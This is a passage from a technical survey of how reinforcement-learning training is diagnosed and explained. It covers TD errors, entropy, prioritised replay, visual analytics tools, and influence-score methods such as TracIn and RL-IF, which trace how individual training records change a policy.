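The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between prediction and outcome from which PPO builds its advantage estimates. The DQN version uses Q-values:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the driving agent estimates that speeding up has a value of 20. It speeds up, earns a reward of 0.4, and ends up close behind another vehicle, where its best action has an estimated value of 15. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is $0.4 + 0.99 \times 15 - 20 = -4.75$. The error is negative because speeding up turned out worse than expected, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm lowers the estimate from 20 to about 19.5.

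A poor policy can have a small TD error, because the agent can accurately predict the results of driving badly. A car that crawls along in the right-hand lane forever receives a reward of 0.1 per step. If the network correctly values this at 10, the TD error is $0.1 + 0.99 \times 10 - 10 = 0$, although a car that drove safely at full speed would have a return of 50.

An ordinary DQN replays stored records at random. Prioritised experience replay favours records with large TD errors, and draws record $i$ with probability

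$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}},\qquad p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon_0$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$, the algorithm draws a record with an error of 4.75 about ten times as often as one with an error of 0.1. It partly compensates by making smaller updates for frequently drawn records.

An experience may have high priority because it records a rare crash from which the agent still has a lot to learn, or because its outcome was random and no amount of training would make it predictable. Priority does not measure how much an experience changed the policy, which influence scores try to estimate.

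### Values and entropy

Rising Q-values can mean the agent is getting better, but they can also come from overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 20, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is then 20.5 on average. The DQN's targets use the higher estimate, so this error can spread to other states. An average Q-value can also rise because the agent now spends more time in easy situations.

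The entropy of the action probabilities measures how random the policy is in a given state:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy is 2.32 bits when all five actions are equally likely. It is 0.25 bits if the driving agent speeds up with probability 0.97 and the remaining probability is split equally among the other four actions.

Deshpande (2020) writes in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that entropy should fall as a policy improves, because the agent learns which action suits each situation. But he notes that entropy also falls when the training program reduces random exploration on a fixed schedule. It can also fall because the policy collapses and the agent settles on one action whatever the state.

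A developer can rule out the schedule by calculating entropy with the programmed randomness switched off. They can then distinguish learning from collapse by comparing the entropy within each state to the entropy of the agent's actions overall. Suppose a car meets open road and close traffic equally often. If it always speeds up on the open road and always slows down in traffic, the entropy is zero in each state but 1 bit overall. If it slows down everywhere, both are zero.

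Large variation in TD error can also have more than one cause. Deshpande saw it in an agent controlling a simulated running robot and suggested that the value network was overestimating values. The agent could also have been reaching unfamiliar states, where even a good value network makes large errors at first.

### Separating rival causes

Some signals are products of several factors, and measuring each factor narrows down the cause of a change. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) does this for models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. One of its measures is the share of problems that a model fails alone but solves by calling the tool, which is the product of three probabilities: that the model fails alone, that it calls the tool on those problems, and that the call then leads to a correct answer.

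Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives a share of 0.15. The share drops to 0.09 if the first probability falls to 0.3 because the model gets better at solving problems alone, if the second falls to 0.36 because it calls the tool less often, or if the third falls to 0.3 because it uses the tool less well. A plot of the share alone would look the same in all three cases, even though the first change is an improvement and the last is a decline.

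Reward may also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, has a dashboard that shows why attempts ended, alongside entropy and other learning signals. When reward drops, developers first check these reasons for infrastructure failures. In one run of 34,816 attempts, 94.1 per cent finished normally. The system excluded timeouts and setup failures from the loss so the agent would not learn from them. It can also regrade results when a faulty checker seems to have given correct answers a score of zero.

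### Agents in a simulated network

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is the most extensive attempt to explain training from such signals. Its agents try to gain control of computers in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of company networks. An agent sees only part of the network at first and gets larger rewards for controlling more important machines. The four test networks have 12, 22, 100 and 500 nodes. Most experiments use deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and some repeat the analysis with PPO.

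The framework has a strategic level, which covers exploration and progress through the network, and a tactical level, which covers Q-values, TD errors and replay priorities.

Goel and colleagues compared two exploration schedules. One agent began with mostly random actions and then relied increasingly on its value estimates, while the other did the reverse. The first agent discovered more of the network and earned more reward, especially in the larger networks. They attribute this to broader early exploration. However, the second agent's share of random actions rose by half a percentage point per step, up to 90 per cent. If a step means one action, the share reached that limit after about 180 steps, less than a single episode, so the second agent acted randomly much more often overall. This could have lowered its reward regardless of what it had learned.

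They also divided the agents' activity into an early phase, when the agents controlled less than half of the network, and a late phase. Cumulative reward was higher in the late phase in every network, at 611 compared with 385 in the largest. It was also higher in the late phase with thresholds of 30 and 70 per cent, and with PPO. They interpret this as a shift in strategy during training. But the phases depend on how much of the network the agent controls, not on how long it has trained. An agent with a fixed policy could also collect more reward as it gained control of more machines.

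At the tactical level, the researchers averaged each action's Q-values over the states the agent visited. The averages were low and similar at first, but after 25 to 40 episodes one action stood out in each network. In the largest network, this action gathered information, while in the two middle-sized ones it exploited a machine the agent already controlled. The averages show when a general preference appeared, but not which states produced it or whether the agent chose the same action in all of them.

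### When prioritised replay does harm

Goel and colleagues found that prioritised replay, which developers often add to speed up learning, made learning less stable and lowered the final reward in the networks with 100 and 500 nodes. TD errors also stayed high for longer than with ordinary replay.

Their explanation is that the algorithm kept replaying surprising but short-lived experiences, which added noise to the value estimates. They say the signals rule out poor settings, too little exploration and too little training as the cause. But they used only one standard set of prioritisation settings, and a weaker preference for large errors might have done no harm.

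The higher TD errors could also be partly due to how they were measured. Suppose 90 stored records have an error of 0.1 and ten have an error of 5. The average error is 0.59 if records are drawn at random, but about 2.7 if they are drawn by priority with $\alpha = 0.6$, even though the network and the stored records are identical. If Goel and colleagues averaged over the replayed records, prioritised replay would have raised the curve without making any estimate worse. Measuring both agents' errors on the same randomly chosen records would avoid this.

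The experiment is good evidence that these prioritisation settings harmed learning in these networks. One could test the explanation by limiting how often the algorithm replays any one record, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, and checking whether the reward recovers.

### Signals before a collapse

Goel and colleagues also recorded a PPO agent's entropy and score margin over 50 episodes in the 500-node network. The score margin is the difference between the two highest action scores before the softmax. A margin of 1 makes the top action 2.7 times as likely as the next one, and a margin of 5 makes it about 150 times as likely.

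Until episode 18, entropy was high, the margin was close to zero and the agent's most probable action kept changing. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero and the margin rose sharply. Reward was still improving at that point, but it later collapsed and did not recover. The agent favoured one action until episode 27, then switched to another for the remaining episodes.

A developer watching entropy would have had some warning before the reward fell. However, the framework treats falling entropy as a sign of both successful convergence and collapse. It describes a collapse as an "excessive" concentration of probability but gives no threshold. The warning would be more useful with a known false-alarm rate, which would require counting how often entropy falls similarly in runs that go on to succeed.

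Goel and colleagues conclude that the reward collapse resulted from the loss of entropy. The order of events fits this, but a common cause could produce the same order. For example, a few bad advantage estimates could have pushed the policy towards a useless action, with reward falling only after the agent had stopped trying alternatives. Entropy, the margin and the most probable action also come from the same action scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

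One could restart training from episode 18 with a larger bonus for keeping entropy high. If the reward no longer collapsed, the loss of entropy was probably part of the cause. If it still collapsed, that explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

### Changing the environment on purpose

The clearest evidence for TD error as a diagnostic comes from an experiment in the 12-node network. Goel and colleagues trained one agent in an unchanging environment and two in environments that changed during training. In one changing environment, the simulator repeatedly reset machines the agent controlled, each with a 30 per cent probability. In the other, it disabled the agent's best action at two points in training.

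In the unchanging environment, the average TD error dropped from about 0.013 to 0.001, then rose slightly. With random resets, it stayed between 0.003 and 0.006, and the reward was 60 to 70 per cent of normal. When the simulator first disabled the best action, the TD error rose about sevenfold, then quickly fell back. It rose less the second time, and the reward dipped only briefly both times.

Because the researchers chose when to disable the actions, the experiment shows that TD error can respond strongly to a change that is barely visible in the reward. But TD error can also spike without a change in the environment. It did so in an earlier experiment on the 500-node network, and Goel and colleagues suggested that those spikes came from the discovery of new routes.

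They also interpret the recovery as the policy reorganising. TD error measures value estimates, so a direct test of this interpretation would compare the agent's choices in the same states before and after each change.

### Two snapshots with SHAP and LIME

Goel and colleagues compared their signals with SHAP and LIME, which score the features behind a single decision. The PPO-style policy they examined had action scores from about −0.75 to 0.5 at episode 10, with no action clearly preferred. By episode 25, the scores ranged from about −7 to 7.5. The top action, at 7.5, was about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as the next, at 6.

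They then applied SHAP and LIME to that top action. At episode 10, both gave small scores to many features. At episode 25, both gave their largest positive score to a feature that recorded earlier success with the same action, while features that recorded failures had negative scores. LIME also showed an early influence from success with a related action.

Goel and colleagues rate SHAP and LIME low in diagnostic value and their own framework high, because feature scores are snapshots and can't show how learning proceeds. But the action scores in this comparison were also snapshots of the same two episodes. A developer could also run SHAP at every checkpoint, although Beechey and Şimşek's work shows that comparing the results over time has its own difficulties. Unlike the action scores, the feature scores also indicate which inputs the preference depends on.

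The comparison also shows that a growing gap between action scores is not always a warning sign. Here, Goel and colleagues describe the growing gaps as a sign that the policy was converging on purposeful behaviour, whereas in the 500-node run they describe a growing gap between the top two scores as part of a collapse.

### What the experiments changed

Goel and colleagues write that their framework links learning to behaviour by "exposing the causal mechanisms that govern policy formation under uncertainty". The table compares four of their main claims with what they deliberately changed.

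| Claim | Deliberately changed | Only measured |
|---|---|---|
| Broad early exploration improves learning | Exploration schedule | Reward, nodes discovered |
| Prioritised replay harms learning by repeating short-lived experiences | Replay method | TD error, priorities, Q-values, reward |
| Loss of entropy leads to a collapse in reward | Nothing | Entropy, score margin, top action, reward |
| TD error shows adaptation that reward hides | Environment | TD error, reward |

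Agents trained with deep Q-learning and PPO developed broadly similar preferences. This result makes it less likely that the preferences were peculiar to one algorithm, but it does not explain how either agent acquired them.

The researchers changed replay and the environment, which supports causal claims about the overall effects of those changes. They did not directly set the entropy, Q-values or TD errors in any experiment to test the effect on the policy, so these signals may be part of the mechanism or by-products of it.

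Goel and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from simulation, with one learning agent at a time and networks simpler than real ones. They have not tested whether the signals help practitioners find or fix problems.

### Tools for inspecting training

Developers have used visual tools for years to connect these signals with what an agent does. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) examined which strategies a DQN learns and when, using the game Breakout as its example. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the tool's overview, which charts training statistics, and its detailed view, which groups similar stretches of play. The user can search for a pattern of actions, such as at least five repeats of a move right followed by a move left, and watch the matching video.

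This showed stretches where the agent hesitated or repeated a loop without scoring. It also showed random exploratory actions that interrupted a purposeful move and made the agent lose a life. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that made the agent act randomly only when it was stuck hesitating or looping. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps.

| Random actions | Number of random steps | Total reward |
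|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps | 1,269 | 4,199 |
| 2% of steps | 492 | 3,781 |
| When stuck in a pattern | 503 | 4,899 |

The rule earned 30 per cent more than the 2 per cent setting with nearly the same number of random steps, so the timing of those steps mattered. A pattern found in a visual tool led to a change that the researchers could test.

Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that DQNViz suits a single game with a few distinct actions. They designed their own tool, *ReLVis*, for tasks with continuous movements and for comparing many training runs. Developers can use it to see which settings worked best and how behaviour changed during a run. It draws each episode as a "squiggle", a small curve that traces the agent's observations in two dimensions, so episodes with similar behaviour have similar shapes.

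The squiggles and videos showed that an agent trained to swing a pendulum upright learned to do it with two swings before it learned to do it with one. A two-legged walker learned a successful gait but later returned to failed behaviours. Saldanha and colleagues suggested that a lower learning rate might help, because the walker's behaviour changed so rapidly. They drew this hypothesis from the pictures and did not report retraining the walker to test it.

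Deshpande's Vizarel, from 2020, lets a developer find which experiences the agent predicts badly and see what they have in common. It draws the replay buffer as a map of dots, with similar experiences close together and larger dots for larger TD errors. Pointing at a dot brings up an image of that experience, and selecting a group shows which actions the agent took there. If the large dots for a driving agent all showed close traffic, a developer would know which situations to investigate, but not whether the problem lay in the policy, the value network or the unpredictability of other drivers.

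More recent tools also show how training signals relate to each other. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026) uses four plots to study an agent that controls the orientation of a simulated spacecraft. The plots help show which states produce large TD errors and how the policy's weights move as those errors change. Two of them show the value network's loss and the policy's loss as surfaces over the two directions in which the weights varied most during training.

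The policy's surface uses the value network from the end of training, so it shows how good each earlier policy looks in hindsight. A policy may appear to move in the wrong direction on this surface when it was following the value estimates available at the time. Liu and colleagues developed the plots because reward and TD error curves alone do not show exactly why training fails.

*UNIPO* (2026) is an interactive web tool for language models that connects training curves to the calculation of the objective for individual tokens. It helps developers see how different algorithms turn the same kind of feedback into updates.

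## Which experiences caused the change?

A training log shows when something changed, but not which experiences caused the change. An influence score estimates how much one training record raised or lowered a chosen quantity, such as the probability of slowing down in close traffic.

### Splitting an update among its records

Let the target $f(\theta)$ be any number that depends smoothly on the policy's weights $\theta$. If an update moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, a first-order expansion gives

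$$f(\theta+\Delta\theta)-f(\theta)\approx\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the target rises as each weight increases. The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

PPO moves the weights in the direction that raises its objective. Each record $z_i$ in the batch contributes $g_i$, the gradient of its own part of the objective. With a learning rate $\eta$, the weights change by $\eta\sum_i g_i$, so

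$$f(\theta+\Delta\theta)-f(\theta)\approx\eta\sum_i \nabla f(\theta)\cdot g_i$$

The change in the target is a sum with one term per record. The influence score of record $i$ is the inner product $\nabla f\cdot g_i$.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the target's gradient is (1, 2) and the record's gradient is (0.5, −1). The score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. The record raises the first weight, which raises the target, but it lowers the second weight by twice as much, and the target depends more strongly on the second weight. With a learning rate of 0.005, the record lowers the target by 0.0075. If the target is the logarithm of the probability of slowing down, a probability of 40 per cent falls to about 39.7 per cent.

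PPO maximises its objective, so a positive score here means that the record pushed the target up. In supervised learning, training minimises a loss, and the target is usually a loss too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a positive inner product then means the update lowers the loss on the test example. In both cases, a positive score usually marks a helpful record.

Garima, Liu and colleagues developed this method, called TracIn, for supervised learning in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). They checked the first-order approximation on a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978. They also mislabelled 10 per cent of the images in a standard photograph collection, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80 per cent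 of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and the exact version also assumes that each update uses a single example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls these assumptions unrealistic. Many reinforcement-learning agents use Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, so an example's gradient no longer gives the exact direction in which that example moves the weights.

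### Scoring the records of one round

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to PPO by treating each round of training separately. The records stay fixed within a round, so the method can add up a record's scores over all the updates that used it. The totals describe how the round's 2,048 records turned one checkpoint into the next.

They used two targets. The action target, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is for asking which records made one action more likely in one state. The return target is for asking which records helped the agent learn its task:

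$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big]$$

This measure rises when actions with positive estimated advantages become more likely and those with negative ones become less likely. Hu and colleagues chose it over the return because returns are noisy and reinforcement learning has no fixed test set. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, so the round's records can serve as the test data.

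At the start of a round, the ratio between the new and old probabilities is 1 for every record, and the gradient of a record's PPO objective is $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The gradient of the return target is the average of this expression over the round. A record's score therefore measures how far it pushes the weights in the same direction as the average record, and a harmful record is one that pushes them in the opposite direction.

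The majority is a good guide if most of the advantage estimates are roughly right, but if most were wrong in the same way, the accurate records would look harmful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that individual estimates may be wrong but argue that the combined signal is reliable as long as PPO is improving the policy.

### What harmful records had in common

Hu and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative return scores in FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Many were poor moves with positive advantage estimates or good moves with negative ones. In a larger grid world, the agent turned away from the goal, but that move still received a positive advantage estimate.

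To check this pattern, they estimated the true advantages in FrozenLake by averaging the returns of many episodes. Many harmful records had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, and the errors were large. Agreement between estimated and true advantage fell steadily from the most helpful records to the most harmful.

In this task, the experiences that held learning back were mostly ones whose advantage the agent had estimated wrongly. The value network produces those estimates, so it is as much a part of the explanation as the experiences are. A developer who found such records when training a highway-driving agent might do better to improve the value network than to change the traffic.

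A simpler way to look for harmful records is to check for wrong advantage estimates. Discarding records on that basis worked about as well as using influence scores in FrozenLake, but in the larger grid world it left the agent worse off than ordinary PPO did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent visited each state there too rarely for a good estimate of the true advantage. Favouring records with large TD errors also had mixed results, speeding up learning in FrozenLake but slowing it in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

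### How a driving agent learned to slow down

With the action target, Hu and colleagues followed one response of their driving agent, which was slowing down close behind another vehicle. Its probability rose steadily during training, and the most influential records went through three phases:

- **Association.** At first, the top records were those where the agent slowed down and had a positive advantage estimate, or did something else and had a negative one. The traffic in the record hardly mattered.
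- **Clustering.** Later, the top records followed the same rule but came mainly from states like the target state, with the car close behind another.
- **Saturation.** As learning levelled off, most scores were close to zero and noise decided which records came out on top.

A short calculation suggests why the phases occur in this order. For the weights of the network's last layer at the start of a round, the influence of a record with state $s'$ and action $a'$ on action $a$ in state $s$ is

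$$\hat A\,\times\,(h_s\cdot h_{s'})\,\times\,(e_a-\pi_s)\cdot(e_{a'}-\pi_{s'})$$

Here $h_s$ lists the outputs of the last hidden layer, $\pi_s$ lists the five action probabilities, and $e_a$ is a list with 1 for action $a$ and 0 for the others. If all five actions have a probability of 0.2, the last factor is 0.8 when the record's action matches the target action and −0.2 when it doesn't. Records of slowing down with a positive advantage and records of doing something else with a negative advantage therefore both get positive scores.

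The middle factor measures how similarly the network represents the two states. If an untrained network represents most traffic similarly, this factor barely varies, and the ranking depends mainly on the action and the advantage. Once the network represents close traffic differently from an open road, records from close traffic dominate the ranking. If the agent becomes almost certain to slow down, $e_a-\pi_s$ is close to zero and all the scores shrink. Hu and colleagues do not test this account, and the other layers complicate it.

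They measured the clustering by linking records from similar states and averaging the squared differences between their normalised scores. If two linked records have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the squared difference is 0.01, whereas scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.64. The average was high in the first phase, dropped sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The fully trained network determined which states counted as similar, so the drop shows that records from traffic states the final network treats as similar came to have similar influence. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height.

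### Using a whole behaviour as the target

The action target covers one action in one state, and a developer is more likely to ask why the agent tailgates in general. Rachum and colleagues propose using a behaviour measure $m$, a number that says how strongly a policy shows a pattern of action, in place of $f$:

$$I_i=\nabla_\theta m(\pi_\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta,z_i)$$

If the target is the tailgating measure, a positive score means that a record made the agent tailgate more. Adding up the scores within each round would show when tailgating emerged, and inspecting the highest-scoring records might show what those experiences had in common.

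The measure can also express a contrast. To find out why the agent slows down rather than moving left, one would use the difference between the two probabilities:

$$m(\pi)=\pi(\text{slow down}\mid o)-\pi(\text{left}\mid o)$$

A record that made both actions more likely by the same amount would score zero, but it would score above zero if the target were slowing down alone. The same approach could work for language models. Rachum and colleagues suggest measuring sycophancy, the habit of flattering or giving in to users, by the probability of replying "You're right to push back". This remains a proposal. The highest-scoring records for a real behaviour might also have nothing recognisable in common.

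### Training without the harmful records

If the scores are right, removing the harmful records should improve training. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing every record with a negative return score from a single round, then training again from the same starting weights. This usually led to a higher return than training on all the records. Removing a similar number at random usually lowered the return.

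This experiment removed records and measured the result, so it supports a causal claim, but only about the removed records as a group. In one round of the driving task, both ordinary PPO and filtering made the policy worse. Filtering would be expected to fail there, because the majority of the records was evidently a poor guide.

Hu and colleagues then built the filter into training and called the method iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Across six tasks, it needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. In the driving task, it reached PPO's best result in 60 per cent less time. Calculating the scores took 0.13 seconds per round, compared with 3.3 seconds for PPO's updates.

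These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several filter strengths and reported the best one for each task. The best filter removed half of the records with negative scores for driving, but only a sixteenth for a walking robot. In LunarLander, removing an eighth of the negative-score records reduced the number of rounds by an average of 28 per cent, but removing all of them reduced it by only 9 per cent. Each score estimates a record's effect when all the others are present, so the effect of removing thousands of records together may differ from the sum of their scores. For the same reason, an explanation that lists the top hundred records does not show that those records jointly produced the change.

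The filter also worked on a language model with 2.7 billion weights that was learning to write less toxic text. Each record was a prompt with a complete answer, and a toxicity detector provided the reward. IIF discarded about half of the records and needed a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time to match ordinary PPO. The improvement carried over to different prompts and a different detector. It depended on a modified target that used the advantage estimate at the end of each answer. With the original return target, the model learned faster at first but ended no better than with ordinary PPO.

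*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies similar filtering to language models that learn to reason, and also reports better results than standard PPO.

Better training is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes how scores can be misleading in GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. When researchers plant data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, more groups contain both high and low rewards, so the gradients are larger. An inner product of gradients grows with their length as well as their agreement, so the planted data can get high scores just because it produces bigger updates.

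The same paper points out that evaluations of attribution in reinforcement learning have not reported how much results vary between random seeds or between sets of generated answers. It also cites a finding that sycophancy was spread so widely across a set of preference data that filtering it out would have meant removing much of the data. A behaviour like that can't be traced to a short list of experiences.

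### Why one round is not enough

A record also affects which experiences the agent collects later, which a score for one round doesn't measure. Suppose the driving agent moves left, speeds up and crashes. Training on this record makes the agent less likely to do so again, so the record's return score may well be positive. But if the agent then avoids the left lane, later rounds will contain no left-lane records, and it may never learn to overtake. Without the crash record, the agent might have ended up with a higher return.

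The score therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the record, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear counterfactual interpretation.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found that some records that helped to steady the spacecraft in LunarLander had harmful scores over one round but beneficial scores over several. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. Four of the researchers had also worked on Hu and colleagues' paper.

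The direct way to answer a counterfactual question is to remove some data and train again. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues did this in 2023 for agents that learn from a fixed dataset of recorded episodes, or trajectories. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) summarises their method as grouping similar trajectories, training surrogate policies, and attributing importance to the groups that cause the policies to differ most. The hardest part of the problem is that removing data can change what an agent collects later, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

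*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of that work, notes that the method can attribute a decision to only one group. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments.

### Following a record through later rounds

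Liu and colleagues define a counterfactual for agents that collect their own data. They imagine removing one use of a record from one batch, then continuing the training run, with later data coming from the changed policy. The leave-one-out influence is the resulting difference in a target at the end of training:

$$\text{LOO}(z)=f^{\text{return}}(\theta_T)-f^{\text{return}}(\theta_T^{-z})$$

Here $\theta_T$ denotes the final weights, and $\theta_T^{-z}$ denotes the final weights when training omits the record. A positive value means the record helped, as in Hu and colleagues' scores. The reference policy for the return target is now the final policy.

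Calculating this for every record would take an impossible number of training runs, so Liu and colleagues estimate it. Their method, RL-IF, tracks $\Delta$, which approximates the difference between the weights with and without the record. Immediately after the removal, $\Delta$ is the record's missing contribution to one update. Each later update changes it according to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta_{\text{old}}+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

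where $I$ leaves a list of weights unchanged, $b$ is the batch size, $H$ adds up the curvature of the loss over the batch, and $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the difference at the start of the current round.

The term with $H$ is the optimisation effect. If the weights differ slightly, the next batch produces a slightly different gradient, which can shrink or enlarge the difference in weights. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and an average curvature of 2, each update multiplies the difference by 0.8, and about 11 per cent of it remains after ten updates. With a curvature of −2, each update multiplies it by 1.2, and after ten updates it is about six times as large.

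Later updates can turn a harmful record into a helpful one. The record in the first example had a score of 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. Suppose later updates preserve its effect on the first weight but reduce its effect on the second to a fifth. If the target's gradient stays the same, the score becomes 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0.1.

The term with $B$ is the sampling effect, which applies only to rounds after the removal. If removing the record makes some later experience 1 per cent more likely, that experience's gradient counts 1 per cent more. In practice, the method accounts only for changes in the probability of the recorded action in the recorded state. It leaves out changes in which states the agent reaches, so it would miss much of what happens when a car stops using the left lane.

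The program starts with the target's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the updates. This scores all the records in one pass, whereas following every record forwards would be slow.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. They trained for two consecutive rounds and chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 records. For each subset, they removed the records, retrained 32 times with newly collected data, and averaged the change in the target. They then ranked the subsets by this change and by total score, and compared the two rankings. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

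| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but its correlations were modest. With a rank correlation of about 0.2, the scores would put a random pair of subsets in the right order about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The advantage over TracIn is also uncertain, particularly on Ant, where TracIn's results varied widely between seeds.

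The test was hard. The researchers' other experiments on these robots used 4,096 records per round. If this test used the same settings, each subset contained half of the data, and a first-order method cannot be expected to predict the effect of such a large change accurately. Chance variation between retraining runs also keeps the correlation below 1, even for perfect scores. One could estimate that limit by splitting each subset's 32 runs in half and checking how well the halves agree.

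In a separate test, Liu and colleagues kept all later data fixed. RL-IF's scores correlated highly with the results of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly with more rounds. TracIn did well for one round but failed over longer periods. This shows that RL-IF can track a record's effect through later updates, and suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the data changing.

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference on the two robots, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimisation effect alone is often a good approximation. They support this with a proof that the gap between the two versions grows slowly, but the proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks from round to round.

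Two rounds are too few to show that the sampling effect is small in a full training run. A record from the first round can affect the data of only one later round, and a record from the second can't affect any. The driving agent trained for 100 rounds, and the robots in the researchers' main experiments for 500. The estimate of the sampling effect also omits changes in the states that the agent reaches, so the real effect could be large even though adding the estimate makes little difference.

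In FrozenLake, the sampling effect did seem to matter. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the results of removing single records, again over two rounds. The correlation was 0.69 for scores that included both effects, 0.46 for scores with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking is tentative. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from the robot results to FrozenLake's lower curvature and to a learning rate 50 times as high. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate for their driving agent, so the sampling effect could matter for that agent too.

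Even a perfect leave-one-out score can miss a cause. Garima and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains near copies of an example, removing one of them may change nothing, although together they are influential. For example, a driving agent that has crashed 300 times in similar traffic would probably still learn to brake if any single crash were removed. Each crash would then have an influence near zero, even though together they taught the agent to brake. To measure their combined influence, one would have to remove the whole group.

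### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues also used their scores to select training data. Their method, RINSE, trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records using the resulting policy, and discards some of those with the most negative scores. It then returns to the starting weights and trains again on the rest. RINSE uses only the optimisation effect, which takes less computation.

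On six tasks, RINSE needed 43 per cent less new experience on average to match ordinary PPO, and it used less than IIF on every task. On Ant, RINSE's best average return was 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for ordinary PPO, although RINSE's figure varied considerably between runs. Scoring and retraining made each round take 62 to 128 per cent longer, and on Ant and FrozenLake RINSE took slightly longer overall than ordinary PPO. Windows longer than about five rounds brought no further benefit.

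IIF also looked less efficient in this comparison than in its original tests. Hu and colleagues found that IIF reduced training time in FrozenLake by 31 per cent, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with IIF took 33 per cent longer than ordinary training. The later experiments used a different form of PPO and measured time differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They show that the value of removing "harmful" experiences depends on the rest of the training setup.

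## Do these explanations help people judge a changed agent?

A filter can discard harmful records and speed up training without anyone looking at them. But an explanation should also inform a person, such as a developer deciding whether to release the new version of a driving agent or keep the old one. Researchers have seldom tested whether explanations of training do this.

### Four tests of an explanation

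An explanation of a changed policy can succeed in four ways, and each needs its own experiment.

| Test | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It is faithful to the agent | Alter what the explanation highlights and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly |
| It lets a person predict behaviour | Ask people what the agent will do in new situations |
| It lets a person judge an update | Ask people which version is better and compare their answers with measured returns |
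| It improves later training | Train agents with and without it |

A method that improves training may still fail the other tests. Suppose a program gives the driving agent more practice in the kind of traffic where its return has just risen most, and displays a graph of weight changes beside each choice. If someone shuffled the lines in every graph, the agent would learn exactly as fast, because the program never uses the graphs. But the shuffled graphs would be false, and nobody could use them to predict or judge anything. So REVEAL-IT's training gains can't show that its drawings inform anyone.

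The other tests can also give different results. The full list of 6,016 weight differences is perfectly faithful, but a person can't predict the agent's driving from it. Someone may correctly predict that the new version will overtake more often, but misjudge whether the extra speed is worth the extra collisions. Someone who knows only the two versions' average returns can pick the better one without knowing what changed.

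### Showing where two agents disagree

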